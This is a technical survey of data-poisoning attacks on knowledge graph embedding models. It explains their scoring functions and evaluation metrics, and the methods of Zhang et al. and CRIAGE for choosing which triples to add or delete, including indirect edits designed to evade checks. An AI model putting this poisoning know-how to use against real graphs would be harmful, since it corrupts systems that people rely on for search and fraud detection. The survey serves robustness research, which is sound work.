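# Robustness of knowledge graph embedding models to adversarial changes in their training data

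## Knowledge graph embeddings and how their training data can be attacked

A knowledge graph is a collection of facts, each linking two entities (such as people, companies, proteins or places) by a named relation. Each fact is called a triple and written (head, relation, tail) or (h, r, t). Search engines, recommender systems and question-answering systems use these graphs, but almost all of the graphs are missing facts. Knowledge graph embedding models are a standard way to fill these gaps. Such a model learns a vector, or embedding, for each entity and relation, and combines the vectors into a score for how plausible a new triple is. Because the model learns only from the triples already in the graph, someone who can add, delete or alter a few of them can change what it predicts after its next training run. Since 2019, researchers have tried to measure how much such changes affect the model's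 predictions.

*Poisoning Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Relation Inference Patterns* (Bhardwaj, Kelleher and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with an imagined fraud-detection graph of people and bank accounts. The graph might contain the triple (Karl, owns, Account42) and its inverse, (Account42, is owned by, Karl). It lacks the triple an investigator cares about, (Karl, affiliated with, Joe the mobster), but the model rates that triple as true. An attacker then adds triples that connect Karl to Bob, whom nobody suspects. After retraining, the model rates Karl's link to Joe as false.

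The task in this example is link prediction: given a query with one entity left out, such as (Karl, affiliated with, ?), the model ranks every entity in the graph as a possible answer. It can do this because some facts help predict others. *Complex Embeddings for Simple Link Prediction* (Trouillon, Welbl and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a person's country of birth, which follows from their city of birth if the graph contains it. Nationality is harder to predict because someone born in Athens need not be Greek, so the model has to weigh several facts. In Freebase and DBpedia, two large general-purpose graphs, more than 66% of the people have no birthplace listed, according to figures cited in *Convolutional 2D Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (Dettmers, Minervini and colleagues, 2017).

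Planting a fact can require very little access. Volunteers edit Wikidata directly, and DBpedia's software extracts its triples from Wikipedia, which volunteers also edit. *Towards Robust Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs* (2021) treats planted facts as a practical threat because software builds most knowledge graphs from public, crowd-sourced information, and there is too much of it to check thoroughly. Xi, Du and colleagues (2023) point out in *On the Security Risks of Knowledge Graph Reasoning* that the exposure differs by field. A cyber-security graph is useless unless it quickly takes in new threat reports from open sources. Curators of biomedical graphs rely more on vetted sources, but the graphs have grown so large that they increasingly need third-party data too, some of it wrong. These arguments concern the opportunity to plant facts and are not evidence that anyone has attacked a deployed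 embedding model this way.

### Four scoring functions

Models differ mainly in their scoring function f(h, r, t), which turns three embeddings into one plausibility score. Four models recur in the attack literature. In the table, h, r and t stand for the embeddings themselves, each a list of k numbers (usually 200 in the 2021 experiments), and the subscript i marks the i-th number in a list.

| Model | Score f(h, r, t) | Family |
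| --- | --- | --- |
| DistMult | Σ hᵢ rᵢ tᵢ | multiplicative |
| ComplEx | real part of Σ hᵢ rᵢ conj(tᵢ) | multiplicative |
| ConvE | g(vec(g([grid(h); grid(r)] ∗ ω)) W) · t | multiplicative |
| TransE | −‖h + r − t‖ | additive |

DistMult multiplies the numbers at each position of the three lists together and adds up the products (Σ means "sum over all i"). *Embedding Entities and Relations for Learning and Inference in Knowledge Bases* (Yang, Yih and colleagues, 2014) derived it from a larger model, which gives each relation a full k-by-k matrix, by keeping only the diagonal. On a sample of Freebase, DistMult put the correct answer in the top ten for 57.7% of test queries, against 51.9% for the larger model. Swapping head and tail leaves DistMult's score unchanged, so it assumes that every relation holds equally in both directions. *Knowledge Base Completion* (Kadlec, Bajgar and Kleindienst,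 2017) calls this assumption "clearly unrealistic", and later attacks exploit it.

ComplEx fixes this by using complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part (a multiple of i, where i² = −1). Before the multiplication, conj flips the sign of the tail's imaginary part, so the head and the tail no longer play the same role. For example, with single-entry embeddings h = 1, r = i and t = i, the score is 1 · i · (−i) = 1. Swapping head and tail gives i · i · 1 = −1. Scores are still symmetric when the relation's embedding is purely real, and they change sign under the swap when it is purely imaginary, so the same formula covers both "is a sibling of" and "is older than".

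ConvE applies a small neural network before the multiplication. It arranges the head and relation embeddings as two rectangular grids (grid), stacks them, and slides a set of small learned filters ω over the stack, an operation called convolution and written ∗. It then flattens the result into one long list (vec) and uses a learned matrix W to reduce that list to k numbers. The dot · multiplies each of these by the matching number in the tail embedding and adds up the results. In the original model of Dettmers and colleagues, the function g sets negative numbers to zero. In the 2021 attack papers, g is written as a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve.

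TransE (Bordes, Usunier and colleagues, 2013) represents each relation as a vector. For a true fact, adding the relation vector to the head vector should give a point near the tail vector. The score is −‖h + r − t‖, where h, r and t are the head, relation and tail vectors and ‖ ‖ is the length of the difference, usually Euclidean. The minus sign gives smaller distances higher scores, up to a maximum of zero.

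A triple small enough to score by hand shows the difference. Suppose DistMult has learned Karl = (1, 2), affiliated with = (3, 1) and Joe = (2, 1). Then

f(Karl, affiliated with, Joe) = 1·3·2 + 2·1·1 = 8.

If Bob = (−1, 2), his score as an answer is 1·3·(−1) + 2·1·2 = 1, so the model ranks Joe above Bob. TransE learns vectors of its own, say Karl = (1, 2), affiliated with = (2, −1) and Joe = (3, 2). Karl plus the relation is (3, 1), which misses Joe by (0, −1), a distance of 1:

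f(Karl, affiliated with, Joe) = −‖(0, −1)‖ = −1.

With Bob at (0, 4), the miss is (3, −3) and the score is about −4.24. Joe's scores of 8 and −1 can't be compared between the two models, because only the order of candidates within one model is meaningful.

### Training with negative triples

A knowledge graph records only true facts, so training requires generating false examples, usually by replacing the head or tail of a triple in the graph with another entity. Sharma, Kouagou and Ngomo (2024), in *Resilience in Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, define the candidate negatives of (h, r, t) as all triples produced this way that are absent from the graph. For example, (Karl, owns, Account42) yields (Bob, owns, Account42), but also nonsensical triples such as (Karl, owns, Joe).

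Under this definition, some negatives are true facts that the graph lacks. The triple an attacker targets is usually a fact of this kind, so training may treat it as a negative. If an attacker deletes (Karl, owns, Account42), the model loses a positive example, and training may also use that triple as a negative and lower its score.

Training then adjusts all the embeddings to reduce a loss, a number that is large when true triples score low or negatives score high. Most of the attack studies use cross-entropy, which comes in two versions. The binary version handles each triple separately. It first squeezes the score into a probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−f)), and then charges

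loss = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)],

where the label y is 1 for a triple in the graph and 0 for a negative. A score of 2 gives p = 0.88. If the triple is in the graph, the loss is a mild 0.13; if it is a negative, 2.13. The softmax version compares all the answers to one query at once:

loss = −log( e^f(correct answer) / Σ e^f(candidate) ),

with the sum over every candidate. In the DistMult example, with only Joe (8) and Bob (1) in the running, Joe receives a probability of 0.999 and the loss is close to zero.

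Earlier work favoured a margin loss, which falls to zero once a true triple outscores its negative by a set amount. Yang and colleagues trained DistMult this way, with two negatives per true triple. Kadlec and colleagues report that other researchers later improved the model's results by switching to the softmax loss and changing other training settings. On a Freebase benchmark, Trouillon and colleagues steadily improved ComplEx by raising the number of negatives per true triple from 1 to 100. Dettmers and colleagues avoid choosing a number by scoring each pair (h, r) against all entities at once, so that every entity the graph does not list as an answer serves as a negative. They did this largely for speed, and it cut the time needed to evaluate ConvE on the same benchmark from 3.34 hours to 35 seconds.

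### Ranks, MRR and Hits@k

To test a trained model, researchers hold back some true triples, turn each into two queries, (h, r, ?) and (?, r, t), and check where the model ranks the correct entity. Many queries have several correct answers. Suppose Bob owns three accounts, two of which are in the training graph, and the test query is for the third. A good model may well rank the two known accounts first, which leaves the third at rank 3 even though the model made no mistake. The filtered setting, which nearly everyone uses, removes all other known true answers from the list before computing the rank, so the third account moves up to rank 1.

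Two numbers then summarise the ranks. The mean reciprocal rank (MRR) averages 1/rank over the queries, and Hits@k is the share of queries whose correct answer ranks in the top k. Take three queries with correct answers at ranks 1, 2 and 10:

MRR = (1 + 1/2 + 1/10) / 3 = 0.53, Hits@1 = 1/3, Hits@3 = 2/3, Hits@10 = 1.

Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is very sensitive to changes at the top of the list and barely responds to changes further down. Suppose three correct answers have ranks 1, 2 and 10, which gives an MRR of 0.53. If an attack pushes the first answer to rank 2, MRR falls to 0.37, a loss of 31%. If it instead pushes the third answer to rank 100, MRR falls only to 0.50. Most attack studies choose targets that the model ranks at or near the top, where dropping one place lowers MRR the most.

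When other candidates score the same as the correct answer, its rank depends on how ties are broken. *A Re-evaluation of Knowledge Graph Completion Methods* (2019) compares placing the correct answer first, last or at random among the tied candidates. For ConvE on the WordNet benchmark WN18RR, all three methods give an MRR of 0.444, so ties are unlikely to explain attack results for that model and dataset.

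### What a poisoning attacker wants, knows and may change

Data poisoning means changing the training data so that the model trained on it behaves as the attacker wants. The attacker can add or delete triples but cannot edit the embeddings directly. In the DistMult example, moving Karl from (1, 2) to (0, 2) would put Bob ahead of Joe, because Joe's score would drop from 8 to 2 and Bob's would rise from 1 to 4. To cause such a move, the attacker has to choose which triples to change and guess where retraining will then put Karl.

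A test-time attack alters the query and leaves the training graph and the model unchanged. Xi and colleagues study this for systems that answer compound queries, such as how to mitigate malware that shows a given set of symptoms. A malware author can add an irrelevant behaviour so that an analyst who observes it writes a misleading query. Plain link prediction leaves an attacker little to manipulate, since each query consists of one entity and one relation. This is probably why work on embedding models concentrates on training data.

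Poisoning also differs from ordinary noise in that an attacker chooses the triples that do the most damage. A careless editor could add one of the same false triples by accident. Sharma and colleagues classify resistance to accidental errors as a separate property, with its own methods.

Studies describe an attacker by goal, access and budget. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses specific facts and tries to push true ones down the ranking or false ones up. An untargeted attack tries to reduce the model's overall accuracy. (Usage varies. *Towards Robust Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs* calls an attack "targeted" only if it forces one particular answer, which Xi and colleagues call a backdoor attack.) Because a fact's rank depends on how its score compares with those of other triples, an attacker can push it down by lowering its score or by raising the score of a decoy triple such as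 (Karl, affiliated with, Bob). In Bhardwaj and colleagues' paper on inference patterns, the attacker raises the decoy's score by adding other triples that make it look likely. They rule out adding the decoy itself, because the filtered setting would treat it as a known fact and remove it from the ranking, so it could no longer push other triples down.

An attacker's access ranges from white-box, where the attacker sees the model's parameters, through score-query, where only output scores are visible, to graph-only. The 2021 papers assume white-box access, which is defensible as a worst case for the defender, but an anonymous Wikidata editor would rarely have such access. Xi and colleagues assume an attacker with less access, who holds part of the graph, knows roughly what type of embedding the system uses, and trains a substitute model to plan the attack.

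Attackers are often limited to very few edits. *Adversarial Attacks on Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Instance Attribution Methods* (Bhardwaj, Kelleher and colleagues, 2021), which concerns methods for tracing a prediction back to individual training examples, allows one edit per target triple. The edit must fall within the target's neighbourhood, the training triples that share an entity with it. An attacker looking for a deletion therefore has at most a few thousand candidates. An attacker looking for an addition has far more, because each of the target's two entities can be combined with any relation and any other entity. On the benchmark FB15k-237, that gives 14,505 × 237, or about 3.4 million, candidates for each of the two entities. Retraining the model once per candidate is impractical, so research on these attacks focuses mostly on estimating an edit's effect without retraining.

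### Train, edit, retrain

The standard experiment has the same steps in nearly every study:

1. Train a model on the original graph.
2. Select target triples from the test set, normally ones that this model ranks highly.
3. Let the attack choose its edits, and apply them to the training graph.
4. Train a new model from scratch on the edited graph, with the same settings.
5. Compare the ranks of the target triples under the two models.

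The two 2021 papers by Bhardwaj and colleagues select targets differently in step 2. The instance-attribution paper uses only triples at rank 1 and samples 100 of them for each model and benchmark. TransE on WN18RR had only 15 such triples, so those results come from a very small sample. Because every target starts at rank 1, every original MRR in that paper is 1.00 and cannot improve. The inference-pattern paper accepts any triple ranked in the top ten, which gives it between 1,195 and 5,359 targets.

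These numbers also affect whether an attack's budget is small. The experiments pool the edits for all targets and retrain the model once, rather than once per target. With 100 targets and one edit each, the pool is about 0.04% of the training triples in FB15k-237. The inference-pattern paper allows one decoy for each of a target's two entities, and its simplest attacks add one triple per decoy. For DistMult on the same benchmark, with 3,342 targets, that means up to 6,684 added triples, or 2.5% of the training graph. When edits are pooled, an edit meant for one target can also affect others, and the experiment does not separate this effect from the edit's effect on its intended target.

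Holding the settings fixed in step 4 is essential because settings alone can change the results substantially. On the unedited FB15k-237, DistMult had an MRR of 0.27 in the inference-pattern paper, which used the binary loss, and 0.34 in the instance-attribution paper, which used the softmax loss and different regularisation (penalties that restrain the embeddings). For ComplEx, the figures were 0.24 and 0.34. Both papers also turn off early stopping (ending training when accuracy on a validation set stops rising) so that the clean and poisoned models train for equally long. As a control, both run the experiment with random edits in place of chosen ones.

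### The benchmarks

Nearly all the results come from samples of three graphs: WordNet, a database of how English words relate; Freebase, a collection of general facts; and YAGO3, whose sample here mostly describes people. The inverse rule in the table is a simple program that Dettmers and colleagues wrote to expose a flaw in two of the samples. The last two columns show their results. The FB15k-237 entity count comes from the 2021 attack papers and reflects a light clean-up of the test data.

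| Benchmark | Drawn from | Entities | Relations | MRR of ConvE | MRR of the inverse rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WN18 | WordNet | 40,943 | 18 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| WN18RR | WN18 | 40,943 | 11 | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| FB15k | Freebase | 14,951 | 1,345 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| FB15k-237 | FB15k | 14,505 | 237 | 0.33 | 0.01 |
| YAGO3-10 | YAGO3 | 123,182 | 37 | 0.44 | 0.01 |

WN18 and FB15k are flawed because many of their relations come in inverse pairs. If the test set contains (feline, hyponym, cat), the training set is likely to contain (cat, hypernym, feline), and a model can predict the first by reversing the second. Toutanova and Chen reported in 2015 that 94% of triples in WN18 and 81% in FB15k had such a link to the test set. The inverse rule, which only finds these pairs and reverses them, matched or beat ConvE on both datasets. A high score on either dataset may therefore show only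 that a model has learned which relations are inverses of each other.

Toutanova and Chen therefore removed the inverse relations from FB15k to make FB15k-237, and Dettmers and colleagues did the same to WN18 to make WN18RR. In an attack study with the leak still present, an attacker would only need to find the mirrored triple that gives away the answer. The experiment would then provide little evidence about models that must combine several facts to reach an answer.

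WN18RR is only partly repaired. The inverse rule still reaches an MRR of 0.35 on it because the procedure left in symmetric relations such as "similar to", which are their own inverses. WN18RR is also much sparser than FB15k-237, the other repaired benchmark, and a single edit tends to do more damage where a target has few neighbours. The version of WN18RR that the 2021 papers use has 86,835 training triples over 40,559 entities, compared with 272,115 over 14,505 in FB15k-237.

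## Moving an entity's embedding: the first poisoning study, on TransE

*Data Poisoning Attack against Knowledge Graph Embedding* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) presented the first attack of this kind. The attacker calculates which small movement of an entity's embedding would lower the target triple's score fastest, ranks the possible edits by how strongly each should push the embedding that way, and makes the top few. The attack requires white-box access because every calculation uses the trained embeddings, but it doesn't require retraining.

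The attack moves entity embeddings rather than relation embeddings because a relation's embedding depends on far more triples. In WN18, the average relation appears in about 7,900 training triples and the average entity in about seven. In FB15k, the figures are about 360 and 65. A few edits can therefore change a large share of an entity's triples but only a tiny share of a relation's.

### The direction of the push

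Suppose the attacker decides to move the head. The gradient ∂f/∂h lists how fast the target's score rises as each number in the head's embedding increases. Moving the head along the gradient raises the score fastest, so the attacker wants the opposite direction:

ε* = −ε_h · ∂f(h, r, t)/∂h

Here ε* is the desired shift, and ε_h is a step size that the attacker chooses.

In TransE, the target triple fits perfectly when the head's embedding is at t − r, so the attacker moves the head directly away from that point. In the earlier example, Karl = (1, 2), affiliated with = (2, −1) and Joe = (3, 2). The ideal position for Karl's embedding is (3, 2) − (2, −1) = (1, 3), one unit above its current position, so the attacker moves it down. With a step of 1, the shift is ε* = (0, −1), which moves Karl's embedding to (1, 1) and lowers the target's score from −1 to −2.

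### Ranking deletions and additions

The attacker can't place Karl at (1, 1) directly, and has to find edits that make training likely to move him there. For an existing triple (h, rᵢ, tᵢ), Zhang and colleagues define the benefit of deleting it as

η⁻ = f(h, rᵢ, tᵢ) − λ₁ f(h + ε*, rᵢ, tᵢ).

The first term is the triple's current score. Zhang and colleagues assume that a triple with a high score did a lot to determine the head's current position. The second term is the score the triple would have after the shift, weighted by λ₁. If that score is high, the triple already helps move the head in the direction the attacker wants, so the attacker should keep it.

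Suppose Karl is the head of two training triples. (Karl, owns, Account42) would fit perfectly with Karl at (1, 3), and (Karl, works for, Acme) would fit perfectly with him at (1, 1). Both are one unit away from his current position, so both score −1. After the shift to (1, 1), the account triple would score −2 and the job triple 0. With λ₁ = 1, the benefits are

- account triple: −1 − (−2) = 1
- job triple: −1 − 0 = −1.

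The attacker deletes the account triple, which was holding Karl up near the position that suits the target.

For a new triple (h, rⱼ, tⱼ), the benefit of adding it is

η⁺ = λ₂ f(h + ε*, rⱼ, tⱼ) − λ₃ f(h, rⱼ, tⱼ).

A good addition fits badly now and better after the shift, so training on it should move the head's embedding in the intended direction. For example, a false triple (Karl, owns, Account7) with an ideal position of (1, 0) would score −2 now and −1 after the shift. With both weights at 1, its benefit is −1 − (−2) = 1. There are too many possible additions to score them all quickly, so the attacker scores a random sample.

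Both formulas hold every other embedding fixed and ignore the negative triples in training, so they are only rough guides to where retraining will put Karl. They are quick to compute, though. On a laptop with 4 GB of memory, choosing the edits for one target took 0.13 seconds for deletions and 3.36 seconds for additions. Zhang and colleagues do not report the step size, the weights or the size of the random sample, so anyone repeating the attack has to guess them.

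### Indirect edits

Someone who doubts the triple (Karl, affiliated with, Joe) might check the other facts about Karl and Joe, so Zhang and colleagues also designed an indirect attack, which edits only facts about other entities and relies on the effect spreading through the graph. If Bob is Karl's neighbour, edits to Bob's triples move Bob's embedding, and training then moves Karl's embedding to keep the triple that links them plausible. A defender would have to check the facts about every entity several links away, and the number of these facts grows exponentially with the number of links.

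The attacker plans this backwards from Karl. Given Karl's desired shift ε*, the attacker looks for the shift ε of Bob's embedding b, of length ε_h, that maximises

f(h + ε*, r₁, b + ε) − f(h, r₁, b + ε),

where r₁ is the relation that links Karl to Bob. In other words, Bob should move to where their shared triple fits Karl's desired position better than his current one. On a longer path, the attacker repeats this step for Bob's neighbour and so on outwards, and then uses η⁻ or η⁺ to rank edits to the last entity's triples.

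Well-connected entities weaken the effect of an indirect edit. In a simplified TransE that minimises squared distances and has no negatives, Karl's best position is the average of the positions implied by each of his triples. If Bob moves by one unit, Karl moves by half a unit if he has two triples, and by a hundredth of a unit if he has a hundred. Zhang and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty from the benefit of each indirect edit. It is the logarithm of the average number of triples per entity along the path plus the largest such number, times a weight. They include the largest number because a single hub can block the whole path. In their experiments, however, they edited only the facts of direct neighbours. On such short paths the penalty, as printed, does not distinguish one neighbour from another, so the results provide little evidence of whether it works.

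### Results on WN18 and FB15k

Zhang and colleagues drew 100 target triples at random from the test set, whether or not the model ranked them highly. They attacked TransE, TransR and RESCAL, each with 50-dimensional embeddings. TransR is additive like TransE, but it first multiplies the head and tail embeddings by a matrix specific to the relation. RESCAL is the full-matrix multiplicative model that DistMult simplifies. They did not test DistMult, ComplEx or ConvE.

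The budget for each target was one deletion or six additions on WN18, and four deletions or eight additions on FB15k. The table gives the MRR of the targets after retraining.

| Benchmark | Model | No edits | Random deletion | Chosen deletion | Random addition | Chosen addition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WN18 | TransE | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| WN18 | TransR | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.11 | 0.41 | 0.22 |
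| WN18 | RESCAL | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| FB15k | TransE | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| FB15k | TransR | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| FB15k | RESCAL | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.17 |

On WN18, deleting one chosen triple per target, or about 0.07% of the training triples in total, cut TransE's MRR from 0.39 to 0.11 and RESCAL's from 0.41 to 0.02. The share of correct answers that RESCAL ranked in the top ten fell from 72% to 5%. Random deletions barely changed either model's MRR.

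Additions did less damage than deletions. On WN18, six random additions per target lowered TransE's MRR from 0.39 to 0.30, half the drop that chosen additions caused. On FB15k, chosen and random additions left TransE with the same MRR. Zhang and colleagues attribute the weaker results on FB15k to its larger number of triples per entity. They also found diminishing returns when they raised the budget against TransE on WN18, because the attacker uses the most damaging edits first.

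WN18 is one of the leaky benchmarks, so deleting the target's mirrored triple could explain how a single edit ruined RESCAL's predictions. But Zhang and colleagues' formal definition of the candidates for deletion excludes that triple, because candidates must have the same head as the target, and the target's head is the mirrored triple's tail. They don't list the triples they deleted, so it is unclear whether the leak contributed.

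The indirect attack lowered MRR much less than the direct attack, even with several times as many edits. With five deletions per target on WN18, TransE's MRR fell from 0.39 to 0.35, and with 20 additions it fell to 0.32. On FB15k, 20 deletions lowered it from 0.26 to 0.22, and 60 additions lowered it to 0.23. Some of these changes are no bigger than those produced by random edits. For example, random indirect deletions on WN18 raised TransE's MRR by 0.05. Still, the chosen edits gave a lower MRR than both the unedited graph and the random edits in all 12 combinations of model, benchmark and type of edit, so the effect is probably real. It is less clear that the attack is stealthy, because 60 additions for each of 100 targets come to 6,000 false triples, or 1.2% of FB15k's training set.

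### Re-runs on DistMult, ComplEx and ConvE

Zhang and colleagues released no code, so later researchers had to implement the attack themselves. Bhardwaj and colleagues did this in 2021 for their instance-attribution paper, and widened the pool of candidates from the triples of one target entity to those of both. On WN18RR, the attack lowered TransE's MRR from 1.00 to 0.54, compared with 0.82 for a random deletion from the same neighbourhood. On DistMult and ComplEx, it did no better than random deletion.

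They tentatively explain this by noting that the attack estimates a triple's influence as a difference between two scores, an additive form that might suit additive models better. There are reasons to doubt this explanation. RESCAL and ConvE are both multiplicative, yet RESCAL suffered the largest drop in the original study, and ConvE's MRR fell to 0.71 in the re-run, against 0.82 for random deletion. TransE had only 15 targets on WN18RR, so the gap of 0.28 between chosen and random deletion amounts to about four triples falling from first place to near the bottom. On FB15k-237, where TransE had 100 targets, the gap was 0.09, close to DistMult's 0.07.

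Two studies on explaining model predictions got very different results from the same attack. Rossi, Firmani and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Link Prediction Systems based on Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, wrote their own version of the attack, which deletes one of the head's triples. *eXpath* (2024) reports averages over five runs with publicly available code, probably Rossi and colleagues' code, so the two sets of results may not be independent. The table shows the percentage fall in the targets' MRR on WN18RR after one deletion per target.

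| Model | Random deletion, 2021 | Attack, 2021 re-run | Attack, 2022 re-run | Attack, 2024 re-run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DistMult | 13 | 12 | not tested | not tested |
| ComplEx | 15 | 14 | 65 | 67 |
| ConvE | 18 | 29 | 75 | 79 |
| TransE | 18 | 46 | 70 | 61 |

Rossi and colleagues argue that ComplEx and TransE are the best cases for this attack. In ComplEx, the gradient with respect to the head does not depend on the head's position, and in TransE a small shift hardly changes it, so one fixed step gives a reliable estimate. ConvE's gradient is far less stable. Their argument is consistent with a separate experiment in which they used the method to find facts that would raise a prediction's score, but not with their deletions, which hurt ConvE more than ComplEx on four of five benchmarks.

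The disagreement more likely comes from the choice of triple than from the models. Both teams trained ComplEx with a softmax loss and reached a similar accuracy on WN18RR. Rossi and colleagues also note that test triples in WN18RR seem to be predictable only when their mirrored version is in the training set. An attack therefore does great damage if it deletes the mirrored triple, but almost none if it deletes a different one. Other methods in the 2021 study did find very damaging single deletions for ComplEx, which lowered its MRR to 0.28. The unreported step size and weights could easily change which triple is chosen, as could the wider pool of candidates. *eXpath* gives some evidence that the pool matters. When its own method could choose only from the head's triples, the drop for TransE on WN18RR rose from 0.41 to 0.60. No study has varied these settings one at a time.

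The newest re-run agrees with the 2021 results. *LLMAtKGE* (2025), which mainly tests language models as attackers, also tested deletions chosen by Zhang and colleagues' method on WN18RR. These left DistMult at 0.86 and ComplEx at 0.85, both within 0.02 of random deletion. ConvE fell to 0.71, compared with 0.86 for random deletion, and TransE fell to 0.63, compared with 0.73. ConvE's larger drop relative to random deletion is further evidence against a simple split between additive and multiplicative models.

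The re-runs gave more consistent results for additions, which had little effect in nearly every case. With one addition per target on WN18RR, Bhardwaj and colleagues found MRRs of 0.95 to 0.99 for the three multiplicative models, and random additions hurt TransE more than chosen additions did. In their inference-pattern paper, they tested additions on WN18, one of the original benchmarks. Chosen additions lowered TransE's MRR from 0.65 to 0.43, but random additions near the target lowered it almost as much, to 0.46. The instance-attribution paper attributes the weak results to the random sampling of candidates. Sampling is probably not the main problem, because scoring 20% of the candidates instead of 5% changed the MRR by at most 0.05, and often not at all.

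## Estimating the effect of one edit on DistMult and ConvE

Zhang and colleagues' attack chooses a direction in which to push an entity's embedding, but it doesn't estimate how far retraining will move it. Pezeshkpour, Tian and Singh (2019) estimate this movement in *Investigating Robustness and Interpretability of Link Prediction via Adversarial Modifications* to find the single triple whose addition or removal would most change the target triple's score after retraining. They call their method CRIAGE (Completion Robustness and Interpretability via Adversarial Graph Edits) and test it on DistMult and ConvE.

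Measuring the effect of every candidate edit exactly would require retraining the model once per candidate. *Explaining Neural Matrix Factorization with Gradient Rollback* (Lawrence, Sztyler and Niepert, 2020) reports that training one model on FB15k-237 takes about 15 minutes. Testing the removal of each of the 270,000 training triples would then take nearly eight years (the paper gives "over 2 months", apparently an arithmetic slip). CRIAGE limits the candidates to triples that share the target's tail, (h′, r′, t). Few existing triples share a typical tail, so removals are easy to search. Additions are harder to search because YAGO3-10 allows about 4.5 million per target.

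### From one added triple to a new score

DistMult and ConvE both compute the score f(h, r, t) = z · t, where the vector z depends only on the head and the relation. This vector is the position-by-position product of the head and relation vectors in DistMult, and the output of the small neural network in ConvE. Let z′ be the same vector for the added triple (h′, r′, t), and let p = 1/(1 + e^(−z′·t)) be the probability that the model gives this triple before the attacker adds it. The estimate then takes four steps.

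1. Hold z fixed. The added triple contains the tail, so training on it moves the tail directly. CRIAGE ignores any movement of the target's head and relation. If the tail moves from t to t̄, the target's score changes by z · (t̄ − t).
2. Find the push. Before the edit, training has settled at a point where the gradient of the loss with respect to the tail is zero. The new triple adds a loss of −log p, whose gradient is −(1 − p)z′. Training moves against the gradient, so it pushes the tail towards z′, and pushes harder if the model found the new triple implausible.
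3. Find the resistance. The rest of the training data holds the tail in place. The Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the tail, measures how quickly an opposing gradient builds up as the tail moves. The new triple adds p(1 − p)z′z′ᵀ to it, where z′z′ᵀ is the matrix with z′ᵢz′ⱼ in row i and column j.
4. Balance the two. After retraining, the total gradient should be zero again. A first-order Taylor approximation, which assumes that the gradient changes in proportion to the shift, gives

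0 ≈ −(1 − p)z′ + (H + p(1 − p)z′z′ᵀ)(t̄ − t).

Solving for the shift and multiplying by z gives the estimated change in the target's score:

z · (t̄ − t) ≈ z · (1 − p)(H + p(1 − p)z′z′ᵀ)⁻¹ z′.

In a small example, the target triple has z = (1, 1), the added triple has z′ = (−2, 0), their shared tail is at (0, 1) and the Hessian is the identity matrix. The target's score is 1·0 + 1·1 = 1. The added triple's score is −2·0 + 0·1 = 0, so p = 0.5 and its negative loss gradient is 0.5 · (−2, 0) = (−1, 0). In the first coordinate, the curvature is 1 from the Hessian plus 0.25 · 4 = 1 from the added triple, which makes 2. The tail therefore moves by −1/2 = −0.5 in that coordinate, to (−0.5, 1), and the target's score falls from 1 to 0.5.

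For a removal, Pezeshkpour and colleagues negate the same expression. Strictly, removing a triple should also subtract its contribution to the Hessian, but their formula adds it. The difference should be small if many other triples help determine the tail's position.

### What the estimate leaves out

The biggest omission is that the estimate only accounts for changes in the tail's embedding. Pezeshkpour and colleagues argue that the effect on the target's head and relation is secondary and negligible, and that including it would require third derivatives of the loss, which take too much computation. In ConvE, retraining can also change the filters and the matrix W, and therefore z, even if the head and relation embeddings do not change.

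The linear approximation is also reliable only for small shifts. In WN18, the average entity is the tail of about 3.5 training triples, so adding one more greatly changes the evidence about it.

The formula also omits a subtler effect, the removal of a negative. Pezeshkpour and colleagues train their models as Dettmers and colleagues do, treating every unlisted answer to a training query as a negative. If the graph already contains h′ and r′ with some other tail, then (h′, r′, t) was a negative until the attacker added it. Adding it therefore removes a push away from z′ as well as creating the push towards z′ that the formula includes.

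Pezeshkpour and colleagues derived similar formulas in their appendix for edits that share the target's head or both its entities, and for TransE, but ran no experiments with these formulas.

### Turning a vector back into a triple

For removals, CRIAGE computes the estimate for every candidate and picks the candidate with the largest. For additions, it treats z′ as a free vector and uses gradient-based search to find the value that would lower the target's score most. The attacker must then find a real head and relation that produce this vector.

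A second neural network, the inverter, learns to recover the head and the relation from z. It is the decoder half of an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its own input. The encoder half is the trained embedding model, held fixed, which turns a head and a relation into z. For DistMult, the inverter has a shared linear layer followed by one linear layer for the head and one for the relation. For ConvE, a deconvolution layer comes before these to undo the convolution. On pairs from the WordNet test set, the inverter recovered both the head and the relation in 89.5% of cases for DistMult and 94.2% for ConvE. On YAGO3-10, the figures were 96.4% and 98.0%.

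Those tests used vectors that came from real pairs, whereas the search can return a vector that no pair produces. The formula also doesn't guarantee a best vector. In the worked example, z′ = (0, −10) gives an estimated fall of nearly 10, and longer vectors in the same direction give larger falls. The decoder then has to return a real pair, whose actual z may be far from the one the search found, and the accuracy figures don't measure the resulting error.

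### Accuracy on two small graphs

To check the estimate, Pezeshkpour and colleagues used two graphs small enough for repeated retraining. Nations has 14 entities and 1,592 training triples, and Kinship has 104 entities and 4,006. For each of ten random targets, they removed each neighbouring triple in turn, retrained the model each time, and ranked the triples by how much the target's score changed. They did the same with 200 random candidate additions. The table shows the Spearman rank correlation between each method's ranking and the true one, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

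| Method | Nations, additions | Nations, removals | Kinship, additions | Kinship, removals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Candidate's own score | 0.03 | −0.01 | −0.09 | 0.01 |
| Influence function without Hessian | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| CRIAGE | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Full influence function | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The influence function is an older, general technique that uses the second derivatives of the loss with respect to all the model's parameters at once. It was slightly more accurate than CRIAGE, but it ran out of memory with embeddings of more than ten dimensions. Its running time also grew with the square of the number of entities, while CRIAGE's hardly changed. A candidate triple's own score was useless for predicting the effect of an edit, so the triples a model is most confident about are not necessarily the ones its other predictions depend on.

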